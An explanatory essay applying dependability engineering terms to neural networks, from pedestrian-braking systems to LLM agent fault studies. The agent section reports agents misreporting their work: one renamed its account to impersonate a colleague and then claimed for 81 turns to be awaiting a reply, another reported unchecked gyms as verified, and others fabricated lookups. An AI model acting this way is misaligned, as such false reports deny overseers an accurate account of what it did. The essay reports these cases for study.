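# Dependability as a Framework for Judging Neural Network Safety, and Why Security Failures Become Safety Failures

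## What dependability means

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Engineers of fault-tolerant computers developed the term from 1980 onwards to group reliability, safety, availability and several related qualities. The paper's vocabulary is still standard, and Avižienis and colleagues meant it to cover everything from a single logic gate to a network of computers with its human operators. Researchers now apply it to neural networks too.

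The vocabulary of dependability is easiest to learn from an example, such as a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe such a system, SMIRK, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They built it for a driving simulator and published it with its code and safety documents. A radar tracks whatever is ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from collision, the software passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, which is a neural network. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the software checks whether the image resembles the ones used in training and whether the object moves as a person could. It sends the brake signal only if both checks pass. The system has to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so it can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking when it shouldn't. Either failure can kill,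 though a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed and can do almost nothing about a sudden, needless stop.

Systems of this kind are already on the road, and they do fail. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, which drove three 2023 models at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing a test track at night. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent. Neither slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, much like those on road workers' clothes. The Subaru Forester avoided a collision in every run but one. The technology is improving. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* summarises tests by the motorists' association AAA, in which night-time avoidance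 rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025. The effects of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### Systems, functions and services

In this vocabulary, a system is anything that interacts with other things across a boundary, and whatever lies outside the boundary is its environment. Systems consist of components, which are themselves systems and can be divided further as long as that is useful. The pedestrian detector, SMIRK, and the car together with its driver are all systems, so anyone making a claim about failure has to say which one they mean.

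A system's function is what people intend it to do, and the functional specification describes that function in writing. The service is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be another machine. The detector's user is the software that controls the brakes. The service the detector provides is a stream of outputs, each either "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The millions of numbers inside the detector are part of the service only insofar as they change those outputs.

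### The network inside the detector

A neural network is a long chain of simple mathematical functions. Its input is a list of numbers, here the pixel values of a camera image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function *g* to the sum: *h* = *g*(*w*·*x* + *b*). The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on until the last layer produces the output. SMIRK's detector has 191 layers and about 7.5 million adjustable numbers. It outputs boxes around suspected pedestrians, each with a confidence score, and a score above 0.448 counts as a pedestrian. Training sets the weights, as *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains. A program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures how far the outputs are from those answers, works out which small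 change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the changes, and repeats. Borg and colleagues went through their training images ten times. The trained network contains no written rule for what a pedestrian looks like that an engineer could read and check.

A network that does well on its training images may fit those images and no others. Developers therefore keep some labelled data apart as a test set and count the wrong answers on it. This count is a guide to future performance only if future inputs come from the same probability distribution as the test data. Serban and colleagues warn that accuracy drops when the distribution shifts. Borg and colleagues had engineers who took no part in building their network test it on 208,884 images, showing figures absent from the training data. Among the 92,592 images from within 50 metres, the network missed a pedestrian in 165, an average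 of 0.18 percent, but it missed 16 percent when the pedestrian was only partly in the frame. The images simulated a country road under an overhead sun, with no traffic and never more than one person in sight, so these results are no evidence of how the network would perform at dusk, in rain or in a crowd.

### Fault, error and failure

A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, meaning service that carries out the system's function. This holds even where the specification describes that function badly. SMIRK's overall requirement is to brake for pedestrians, but the requirements for its detector cover only upright ones. The detector can therefore miss someone who has fallen in the road, leaving the car without the braking it needs, and still comply with its own specification. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure that reveals a fault in the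 specification. They concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people sometimes recognise one only by its consequences.

Failure is also distinct from harm. In simulation, SMIRK braked at the first possible frame in all 25 test scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started only 15 metres ahead. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and was running towards the car. The service was correct in both cases, but the car had no room to stop. Conversely, if the system misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the system has failed but nobody is hurt.

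An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. (Machine-learning writers call a wrong answer an "error", but in dependability terms it is already a failure of the network.) A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error, since the actual cause may be unknown. The IIHS researchers could see that two cars had not slowed down, but they did not know why. David Kidd, who wrote the study, thought that the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors". This is a supposed fault, which someone who examines the system might correct.

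Faults, errors and failures form a chain. For example, a detector that encounters a road worker in reflective clothing at night may have a fault in its weights because its training images contained no such clothing. A network can also have several other kinds of fault.

1. By day the fault is dormant. It is there, but it causes nothing.
2. An image of the worker activates it. The layers compute a confidence score of, say, 0.2 where it should be high. This is an error, still inside the detector.
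3. The score is below the threshold, so the detector reports no pedestrian. The error has reached the detector's output, and the detector has failed.
4. For the braking software that wrong report is an external fault. Its own code may be flawless, but its state is now wrong, and it sends no signal. The braking system as a whole has failed.
5. For the car with its driver, the braking system's failure is a fault in turn. If the driver brakes, the chain ends there.

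Many errors disappear before they cause a failure. SMIRK's camera delivers ten images a second, so a pedestrian missed in one may be detected in the next, and the specification allows one miss in five consecutive frames. Sometimes an error does not affect the service at all. For example, engineers scoring the network count a box that fits a pedestrian badly as a false detection, but braking would still be correct.

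The same chain now applies to AI agents, programs in which a language model calls other software. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) treats the failure of a tool server as an external fault for the program that calls it. It also uses the older distinction between content failures, where a result arrives but is wrong or unusable, and timing failures, where it arrives too late or never. For example, a correct brake signal that arrives a second late is a timing failure.

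Not everyone uses the three words in this order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) puts error before fault, following an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which a programmer's mistake is an error and the flaw it leaves in the software is a fault.

### Two definitions

Practically every system fails at some point, so dependability cannot mean the absence of failure. Avižienis and colleagues define it twice. Their original definition is the one at the head of this section, and its key word is "justifiably". Someone must be able to support the trust with evidence, such as tests, analysis, and a record of how the builders worked. For SMIRK's network, there are 34 separate items of evidence. A braking system that had never failed, but that nobody had ever examined, might be very good, but its owners would have little to justify their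 trust beyond a record that could be due to luck.

The second definition calls a system dependable if it avoids failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". In the lecture slides *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie asks when a system becomes undependable, given that it can fail and usually does. Under this definition, it becomes undependable when its failures over a period exceed what its users agreed to accept. The 2004 paper calls this a dependability failure, to distinguish it from a single service failure. Somebody has to write down the acceptable limits beforehand, for stated kinds of fault and a stated environment. For example, SMIRK's detector may miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. One missed pedestrian is a service failure within that limit, but consistently missing one in ten would be a dependability failure.

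By this criterion, the results for the real cars are mixed. According to IIHS, automatic braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. Such a system may well be dependable as a help to an attentive driver in daylight, but many of these systems were not dependable after dark. The limits themselves can also be too strict or too loose. The planners of a new American air traffic control system first allowed it three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 changed this to five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues cite the original figure as an example of an unjustifiably high requirement, which drives up costs and can cause a project to fail. This project failed, with a loss of $1.5 billion.

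### Trust and deserved trust

Dependability is different from the amount of trust that people place in a system's answers, though the first definition can seem to equate them if read loosely. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence". System A depends on system B to the extent that B's dependability affects A's, and trust is present once somebody accepts that dependence. The acceptance may be written in a contract, or it may be implicit, "unthinking", or even "unwilling", where there is no alternative. A driver who reads messages at the wheel because the car brakes by itself trusts the braking system, whatever its record. A person crossing the road also trusts it, without having had any say in the matter.

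The paper draws a practical measure of trust from this: the less provision anyone has made for a component to fail, the more they trust it. By this measure, SMIRK's designers trusted their detector unevenly. When it reports a pedestrian, two more checks follow before the car brakes. When it reports none, nothing else in the software checks the result, and only the driver can catch a missed pedestrian.

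Trust can therefore exceed dependability or fall short of it, and the engineering rule is that a system should be dependable enough for the way others depend on it. The Honda in the IIHS tests had earlier earned a night-time rating of "advanced" in trials with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. A buyer who assumed that the rating also covered road workers wearing reflective strips was trusting the car more than the evidence justified. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, see the same thing happening with chatbots on a larger scale. Because chatbots handle language so well, people treat them as persons and spontaneously trust them as they would a friend. Bloomfield and Rushby think this trust is misplaced because nobody can predict when a chatbot's protective training will hold, and they would allow only the kind of trust people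 give to a well-engineered service. A friendlier tone may well lead people to trust a chatbot more as a friend, but it doesn't make the chatbot more dependable.

### Attributes and means

Dependability covers five attributes, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

- Availability is readiness for correct service: the braking system is working when the car sets off.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service: it goes on working, drive after drive.
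- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment: no one dies through a missed pedestrian or a ghost.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations: nobody has tampered with the weights, and no damaged memory chip has changed them.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repair and modification: engineers can retrain the network on reflective clothing and install the new version.

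Security consists of availability, integrity and confidentiality (the absence of unauthorised disclosure), and it overlaps with dependability because they share the first two. Robustness, a more specialised attribute, is dependability with respect to external faults such as glare or a sticker on the camera. The attributes can conflict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stops in the middle of a task, which may preserve safety but leave the job undone.

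Engineers have four ways to achieve all this. Fault prevention keeps faults from being introduced. Borg and colleagues, for example, wrote a specification of what the training images had to contain and had it formally inspected. Fault tolerance avoids failures even when faults are present. SMIRK does this by checking for unfamiliar images, which is meant to reduce ghost braking. On one set of test images, the check cut false detections within 80 metres from 444 to 13. But on the independent engineers' images it also rejected some real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 percent, still inside the 7 percent limit. Fault removal means finding faults, correcting them and retesting to see whether the corrections broke anything else. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will cause trouble and how serious it will be.

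Fault prevention and tolerance give a system the ability to deliver its service, while fault removal and forecasting give people grounds for confidence in that ability. The word "justifiably" in the first definition refers to these grounds. Avižienis and colleagues recommend using all four methods together because they think engineers rarely if ever achieve any of them fully.

### How the vocabulary arose, and what AI writers call these things

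The terms took more than twenty years to settle. In 1980 a technical committee of the IEEE Computer Society and a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing formed a joint committee on concepts and terminology. Seven position papers followed in 1982, and a synthesis by Laprie in 1985. One rival definition came from the telephone companies and centred on availability, their main concern. A 1992 book, published in five languages, added security and malicious faults. Later work split security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the 2004 paper added the second definition and the account of trust. It described the dependability and security communities as converging. Dependability researchers had realised that accidental faults were only part of the problem, and security researchers had realised that they had concentrated too much on confidentiality.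 The paper also reported that there was still no consensus on how to measure dependability or security.

Bloomfield and Rushby observe that AI researchers tend to use "safety" for everything they want from a system and "trustworthiness" for the means of achieving and assuring it. In the dependability field, safety is one attribute among several, and trustworthiness is a synonym for dependability itself. The literature on agents often uses "reliability" as the overall term, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reads as "dependability".

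Some definitions made for learned models also differ in substance. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (2021) gives both the 2004 definition and one by O'Brien and colleagues, who define dependability as "the probability that a model will succeed when operated under specified conditions". This definition is attractive because developers can estimate that probability from a test set. However, it is close to what the 2004 paper calls reliability, and it ignores how severe the failures are. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand are equally dependable under this definition, even if one misses distant figures while there are still several seconds to look again, and the other misses children who step out just in front of the car.

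## What counts as a fault in a neural network

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses a road worker in reflective clothing. The processor calculated correctly, the memory holds the weights that training produced, and the training program has no bug, so it isn't obvious where the fault lies.

The engineer could blame the weights, since other weights would have produced the right answer. But the engineer could also blame the training images, which showed nobody in reflective clothing, the list of what those images had to show, or the decision that a detector trained on them was fit for night driving. Avižienis and colleagues allow all of these answers, because they define a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error, and causes have causes of their own. In practice, people tend to stop at a cause that someone could have avoided. *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012),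 a theoretical paper about ordinary programs, includes this idea in one definition, which describes faults as "avoidable causes" of failures when a program runs. That definition supports blaming the images rather than the weights, because the developers can photograph people in reflective clothing and retrain the detector, but nobody can read off which of its several million weights to change.

The car industry classifies such cases differently. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains that the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A second standard, still in draft at the time, covers hazards that arise "when no malfunction has occurred", including those due to the limits of a learned algorithm. Under this division, the missed road worker involves no malfunction,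 whereas in the 2004 vocabulary it is a failure caused by a development fault. An investigator who looks only for malfunctions will therefore find nothing to repair.

### Placing network faults in the 2004 scheme

The 2004 paper classifies faults from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. A fault arises during development or use, inside or outside the system, from natural or human causes, and in hardware or software. It is also malicious or not, deliberate or a mistake, accidental or the result of incompetence, and permanent or temporary. That would give 256 combinations, but many make no sense, since a natural fault such as a cosmic ray strike can't be deliberate. Avižienis and colleagues identified 31 likely ones. The scheme predates today's networks, but it covers most of what goes wrong with them.

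| Fault | Arises in | Where | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images | development | inside | a person's mistake |
| Missing kinds of training image | development | inside | an oversight, or a decision to save money |
| Ill-chosen training objective | development | inside | a deliberate decision that turns out badly |
| Coding bug | development | inside | a person's mistake |
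| Damaged weights | mostly use | inside | worn hardware, or radiation from outside |
| Unfamiliar input | use | outside | nature or people, without malice |
| Hostile input | use | outside | people, with malice |

An attacker who tampers with the training data or the weights moves those rows into the malicious classes.

The scheme is most useful for faults that people wouldn't call mistakes. A team may know that its images include no snow and ship the detector anyway, because a winter of filming costs too much. Or it may choose a training objective that penalises every missed pedestrian equally, though some misses are far more dangerous than others. Avižienis and colleagues call these choices deliberate, non-malicious faults and observe that people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. They also distinguish accidents from incompetence, including the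 incompetence of a whole organisation, and expect that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide which of the two was responsible.

Damaged weights are the kind of fault most familiar to engineers of fault-tolerant computers, and their effects can be surprisingly mild. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises an experiment by Rubey and colleagues, who introduced random two-bit faults into a model's weights across 4,300 agent runs. The agents often recovered and completed the task, but used more resources. A few faults led to meaningful errors while the agent otherwise behaved normally, which would make them hard to notice.

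An unfamiliar input is harder to classify. In the 2004 scheme, an external fault can normally do harm only if it meets a vulnerability, which is an internal fault. So when a car's detector trained in summer misses someone in a snowstorm, the blame could lie with the snow or with the gap in the training. The answer depends on the use environment given in the specification. If the maker sold the car for northern winters, the snow was an ordinary input that activated a fault in the network. If the maker ruled out snow and the driver went out anyway, the driver's decision is also a fault. Hostile inputs have the same structure, and Avižienis and colleagues note that an intrusion resembles a physical disturbance that gets through because shielding is missing.

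The scheme fits less well for finding and removing the fault. A coding bug usually sits in particular lines that a programmer can correct, but the effect of a thousand missing photographs is spread over the weights, and retraining changes the network's answers to other images too. The fault may also be hard to reproduce. The 2004 paper calls a fault "solid" if engineers can trigger it at will and "elusive" if they can't. A detector that gives the same output for the same image has a solid fault as long as somebody kept the image. On the road, the fault looks elusive when the next frame differs by a few pixels and the detector finds the pedestrian again.

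### The missing specification

All of this assumes that people can tell a failure when they see one. Critics of applying dependability to learned systems can attack that assumption with a short argument:

1. A failure is a departure from correct service, and correct service is whatever carries out the intended function.
2. Engineers use trained networks where nobody can write out in full what the function requires.
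3. Where nobody can write out what is required, nothing separates correct service from incorrect service.
4. Failure is therefore undefined for these networks. So are errors and faults, since the vocabulary defines them by way of failure.

The claim that nobody can write the requirement out is well supported. Salay and Czarnecki, following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. There is evidence that rules capture such human categories only partly and that people also need examples, which is one reason to train a network. The training set can't replace the missing specification, because a specification covers every input of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, while a training set covers only the examples in it, and nobody can guarantee that these are representative. Training doesn't check the network either, because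 it fits the network to those examples by construction. The same problem arises outside vision. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022) concedes that with complex robots it is sometimes impossible to determine the exact limits of correct behaviour.

The argument fails at its third step, which assumes that a system has no function beyond what is written down. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the function itself, so a detector that misses a fallen pedestrian has failed whatever its requirements say. If the specification doesn't rule out such a miss, the specification has a fault, such as an omission, a misinterpretation or an unwarranted assumption. People can tell that a car has hit a pedestrian without a definition of "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki accept something close to this. They think that a person inspecting a pedestrian classifier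 could spot bad logic in it without a specification, because everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians.

This reply keeps the word "failure" usable, but people can often recognise a failure only once it has happened, whereas the first definition of dependability requires trust that somebody can justify beforehand. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the usual justification is lost. They went through the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, gave double weight to the highly recommended ones, and asked which still work. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, nearly all the testing methods remain but only a quarter of the verification methods do. A pedestrian detector built on a neural network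 has neither a specification nor an implementation that engineers can read.

The reply also makes blame hard to assign. If a detector misses a child on a scooter, the engineers who trained it can object that the requirements never mentioned scooters, and whoever wrote the requirements can answer that a child is obviously a pedestrian. The 2004 vocabulary supports both positions, so it doesn't settle who should repair the detector or pay for the damage. Training can also add behaviour that nobody asked for. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists as open challenges how to identify such behaviour, how to decide whether to accept it, and when to stop revising the specification to account for it.

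Partial specifications help. Salay and Czarnecki propose rethinking the kinds of specification that developers use, since developers may not be able to write a complete one. For example, they could require that a detector's answer stay the same when an image becomes slightly darker, without defining a pedestrian. They can also set a statistical limit, like the 7 percent miss rate that Borg and colleagues allowed their detector. But someone has to label which test images contain a pedestrian before the miss rate can be calculated, so this limit still depends on the human judgement that no one could write down.

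### Four hard cases

**A mistake within the expected error rate.** If a pedestrian detector misses one person, Avižienis and colleagues (2004) count that as a service failure, even if the detector's error rate stays within its limit. The standard that *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* follows defines a failure partly as an inability to perform "within specified limits". If that applies to the detector's overall record, nothing would have failed yet. The first answer seems better, because a limit on failures makes sense only if each failure counts towards it. It is less clear that every such miss has its own fault. There may be no particular image or label that someone could have corrected, and retraining the detector to catch this pedestrian may make it miss another. The remaining candidate is the decision to accept a detector with this error rate,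 but it's odd to call that decision a fault if the limit was reasonable.

Suppose half the people labelling a photograph call a dark shape at the roadside a person and the other half call it a post. There is still a right answer for a braking system, because its function is to avoid hitting people, and either someone was standing there or not. A network that sorts photographs by whether they are offensive is different, because its function refers to people's opinions. If those opinions split evenly, neither answer departs from correct service until someone specifies whose opinion counts, so the missing-specification argument does succeed in this kind of case. Under another conception in *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults*, a fault is an avoidable cause of a negative expert judgement. This conception suits such tasks better, although changing the experts can create or remove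 a fault.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) attributes fluent but false answers to language models maximising the likelihood of text rather than its truth. By that measure, a convincing but invented court ruling may be an excellent output. In a legal research service, it is a content failure, and also what the 2004 paper calls an unsignalled failure, because it comes without a warning. Vinay considers this especially dangerous in larger systems, where other programs use the invented material and nothing raises an alarm. In a courtroom novel, the same text would be correct service. Whether a general-purpose model has failed therefore depends on the service somebody built with it, and the fault may lie in the training objective or in the choice of that model for legal research. Avižienis and colleagues anticipated the second possibility for off-the-shelf components, which can arrive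 with unknown faults and incomplete specifications.

A neural network can give a correct answer by relying on an irrelevant cue. For example, a pedestrian detector might be trained on images that nearly always show people on zebra crossings, so that its score depends mostly on the stripes. When it correctly reports a person on a crossing, nothing has failed, but the weights contain a fault that will show when someone crosses elsewhere. The 2004 paper covers this case because it includes dormant faults and also latent errors, which are present but undetected, but it doesn't explain how to find them. Salay and Czarnecki describe the general problem as a model capturing details that are incidental to its training environment. A test set from the same streets would contain the same coincidence. The developers would need pictures of people away from crossings and of crossings without people, so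 they would first have to suspect that the detector was relying on the stripes.

### Where the faults are in AI agents

An agent has more places for a fault than a detector does. Its language model runs inside a harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, calls tools and keeps track of the task, and the model's outputs at one step become part of its input at the next. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied faults in the software of such systems. They collected closed problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular Python projects on GitHub and used GPT-4.1 to filter out those that weren't about bugs, which left 13,602. They drew a random sample of 385, keeping the proportions of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications. Two of the researchers then read the sample in batches of 25, developing fault categories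 as they went.

The faults fell into 34 types in four groups. Infrastructure and reliability is the largest group, with 155 faults, followed by reasoning and control with 86, context and memory with 67, and tools and integration with 62. (These counts add up to 370, not 385.) The biggest category within the groups, with 72 faults, concerns software dependencies and installation. Even "reasoning and control" consists largely of faults such as a wrong model name, a miscounted number of tokens or a loop without a proper stopping rule. The most common root cause, at 28 percent, was that one component delivered data in a different form from the one another expected. The second most common, at 22 percent, was a change in outside software that a project relied on. In one case, an update to OpenAI's client software dropped a setting that the agent framework still used, and the framework's requests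 failed.

Models may be at fault more often than Shah and colleagues' findings suggest, because the study examined problems that developers had reported and closed, and a framework's developers can repair their own code but not the weights of someone else's model. The 145 developers who answered the survey rated the fault types 3.97 out of 5 for relevance on average, and 84 percent said the list covered the faults they had encountered. Their suggested additions included semantic failures, in which the software runs properly but the content is wrong.

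*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* starts from failed runs instead, including one that did not require any part of the software to break. In a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

For the main study, the researchers took 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, including the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The median fault entered when only 18 percent of the run was over. The kinds of fault were:

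- wrong decisions despite adequate information, 42 percent
- fabrications, such as a lookup that never took place, 26 percent
- observations misread or dropped, 11 percent
- faulty handoffs between agents, 8 percent
- faults in tools and other interfaces, 7 percent
- defective task descriptions, 4 percent
- faults in outside systems, 1 percent

No human checked the forms systematically, and the researchers expect that a check would change some of the labels. A partial test was possible because people had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. The model's choice was within one step of theirs in 59 percent of cases. When the gap was larger, the model had usually picked an earlier step, often one where the wrong assumption first entered a plan.

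In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In one of these, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. A typical response changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes any run in which an agent fully corrected a fatal error in time, and these counts can't show how often agents correct errors.

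The study also found a previously unnoticed fault in one of the collections. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that coordinates the others. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced, and in 21 of those 25, the existing labels attributed the failure to a different agent, usually the one browsing the web.

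*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also covers successful runs. It examines 1,794 attempts at command-line tasks by seven models in three harnesses, with Claude drafting the labels and two people reviewing each one. In the paper, "error" means a wrong step and "failure" means the outcome of the run. Of the 610 successful runs, 71 percent had recovered from at least one error. Error messages and other warning signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but the models responded to at least one while recovery was still possible in 92 percent of successful runs, against 37 percent of failed ones. Successful recoveries were short, with a median of 5 steps. The models date from 2025, and no combination of model and harness passed more than 45 percent of the tasks, so the rates will be different for current agents.

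In the 1,184 failed runs, the median length was 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. One agent tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, the agent carried on as if it had worked, and it built an entire website in the wrong folder before an error message appeared at step 23. Zhao and colleagues traced 58 percent of decisive errors to agents misusing information they had or could have checked. The largest subgroup consisted of unverified assumptions, such as this agent's assumption that its command had worked. Another 33 percent came from a lack of knowledge or ability, and 9 percent from obstacles in the environment.

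*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a simple probability model to illustrate how much recovery matters. At each step, an error-free run has a 3 percent chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently. If errors are never corrected, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If each step also has a 25 percent chance of correcting an existing error, about six in ten survive, although error-free runs still pick up errors at the same rate. The figures are invented for illustration, but the example shows why counting an agent's errors is a poor guide to how often it will fail.

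Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch failures in progress by reading the beginning of a run and judging whether it could still succeed. This monitor caught 18 percent of the runs that could no longer succeed when it was given only the task's name, and 29 percent when it was also given the task's main requirements. Among runs that failed because the agent ignored a stated requirement, the share it caught rose from 3 to 22 percent. An observer who doesn't know what the agent was supposed to do can't see much of what makes these runs failures, but even with that knowledge the monitor missed most of them.

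## Why a reliable network may be unsafe and an unreliable one safe

Suppose a driverless cart carries parts around a fenced factory yard at walking pace. Its pedestrian detector is poor, so its builders made the cart stop whenever the detector's confidence is low. It stops for puddles and shadows, and many deliveries arrive late. The cart is unreliable but fairly safe. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a car on a motorway, because the driver behind might not be able to stop in time.

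A controller can also follow its specification perfectly and cause a disaster. Software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander shut down the descent engines when the landing legs signalled touchdown. As expected, the legs also produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. Although the legs and the software both met their requirements, the software treated these signals as a landing and switched off the engines too early, and the spacecraft crashed.

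### Leveson's argument

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson uses the lander to argue that a system can be unsafe even if none of its parts fail. She concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can therefore meet its requirements and still cause such a loss, or fail to meet them without causing one.

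Reliability isn't sufficient for safety because components that all meet their requirements can still interact in a way that causes a loss. More reliable legs or software would not have saved the lander. A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe, like a chemical plant that produces its chemicals dependably for years while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Reliability isn't necessary either, because engineers can design a system, like the cart, so that its failures leave it in a safe state. Human operators who ignore the prescribed procedure are unreliable too, but they have sometimes prevented accidents by doing so.

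Reliability and safety can even conflict. Leveson gives the example of a pressure tank. A stronger tank bursts less often, but when it does, the pressure inside is higher and the damage may be worse.

One objection is that this argument depends on a narrow idea of failure. For Leveson, a component that satisfies its written requirements has not failed, even if those requirements are bad. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by the intended function. Nobody intended the lander to crash, so by that standard it failed, because of a fault in its specification. The leaking plant also failed if its intended function includes not poisoning people nearby. If failure is defined broadly enough, a perfectly reliable system would have to be safe.

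However, this doesn't help much in practice. Engineers measure reliability against the requirements they have thought of, and testing the lander's software against its requirements would have found nothing wrong. Leveson separates a system's mission, such as making chemicals, from the constraints on how it pursues that mission, such as not releasing toxins. Someone has to look for these constraints separately, whatever people call a violation.

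*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, applies the argument to AI models. Researchers can study the reliability of a model's outputs by examining the model alone, but safety is a property of the larger system in which people use it. A model that works perfectly can do great harm when people use it maliciously, but unreliable outputs need not be dangerous if the surrounding system prevents them from leading to hazards. The paper says this may be "a blessing in disguise", since nobody has made these models fully reliable.

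### When the failure is itself the hazard

Defenders of reliability can reply that some components have no safe way to fail. If a driverless car's detector misses a pedestrian and nothing else in the car can notice, the miss is itself the hazard. A little probability theory shows when this reply works:

P(harm) = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) + P(no failure) × P(harm | no failure)

The vertical bar means "given". The second term of the sum covers harm that occurs although no component failed, as with the lander. Safe stopping makes P(harm | failure) small. The reply holds when P(harm | failure) is large and the second term is small.

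Suppose a detector misses one in 1,000 pedestrians in a car's path, and 80 percent of those misses end in a collision. The car also hits one in 10,000 of the pedestrians it does detect, because it has no room to stop. The total risk is then about 9 in 10,000, and halving the number of misses cuts it to about 5 in 10,000. Now add an attentive driver, so that only 4 percent of misses end in a collision. The risk falls to about 1.4 in 10,000, and halving the misses reduces it only to about 1.2 in 10,000. These figures are invented, but they show that how much the same improvement in the network reduces risk can depend heavily on the rest of the system.

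Leveson accepts that component failures cause accidents, but she thinks they have received most of engineers' attention while accidents from interactions between components are becoming more common as systems grow more complex. Her disagreement with the defenders of reliability is therefore largely about which kind of accident matters more in a given system. For a driverless car's detector, component failures clearly matter a great deal.

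The car industry already takes the surroundings into account. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) explains that the vehicle standard ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how often people are exposed to it, how well the driver can control it and how severe the outcome could be. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. If a manufacturer removes the driver, the hazard becomes harder to control, so the same detector with the same miss rate may need a stricter level.

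*Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) suggests combining the two qualities by ranking hazards according to their impact and requiring their probability to fall in proportion as impact rises. A hazard with a hundred times the impact may then occur only a hundredth as often. The paper concedes that engineers must then reconcile objective and subjective judgements. They can count needless stops and missed pedestrians, but they can't determine from those counts how many needless stops are as bad as one missed pedestrian.

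### Waymo's freeway suspension

A system can also fail dangerously many times before anyone is hurt. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two incidents that the department cited. Three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collision or injuries. It stopped its freeway rides in other states too.

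Waymo had tried to fix this problem before. It paused freeway rides in May, and in June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. It resumed the rides in the summer with new software. In November, the department decided that the earlier corrections had not been enough (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*).

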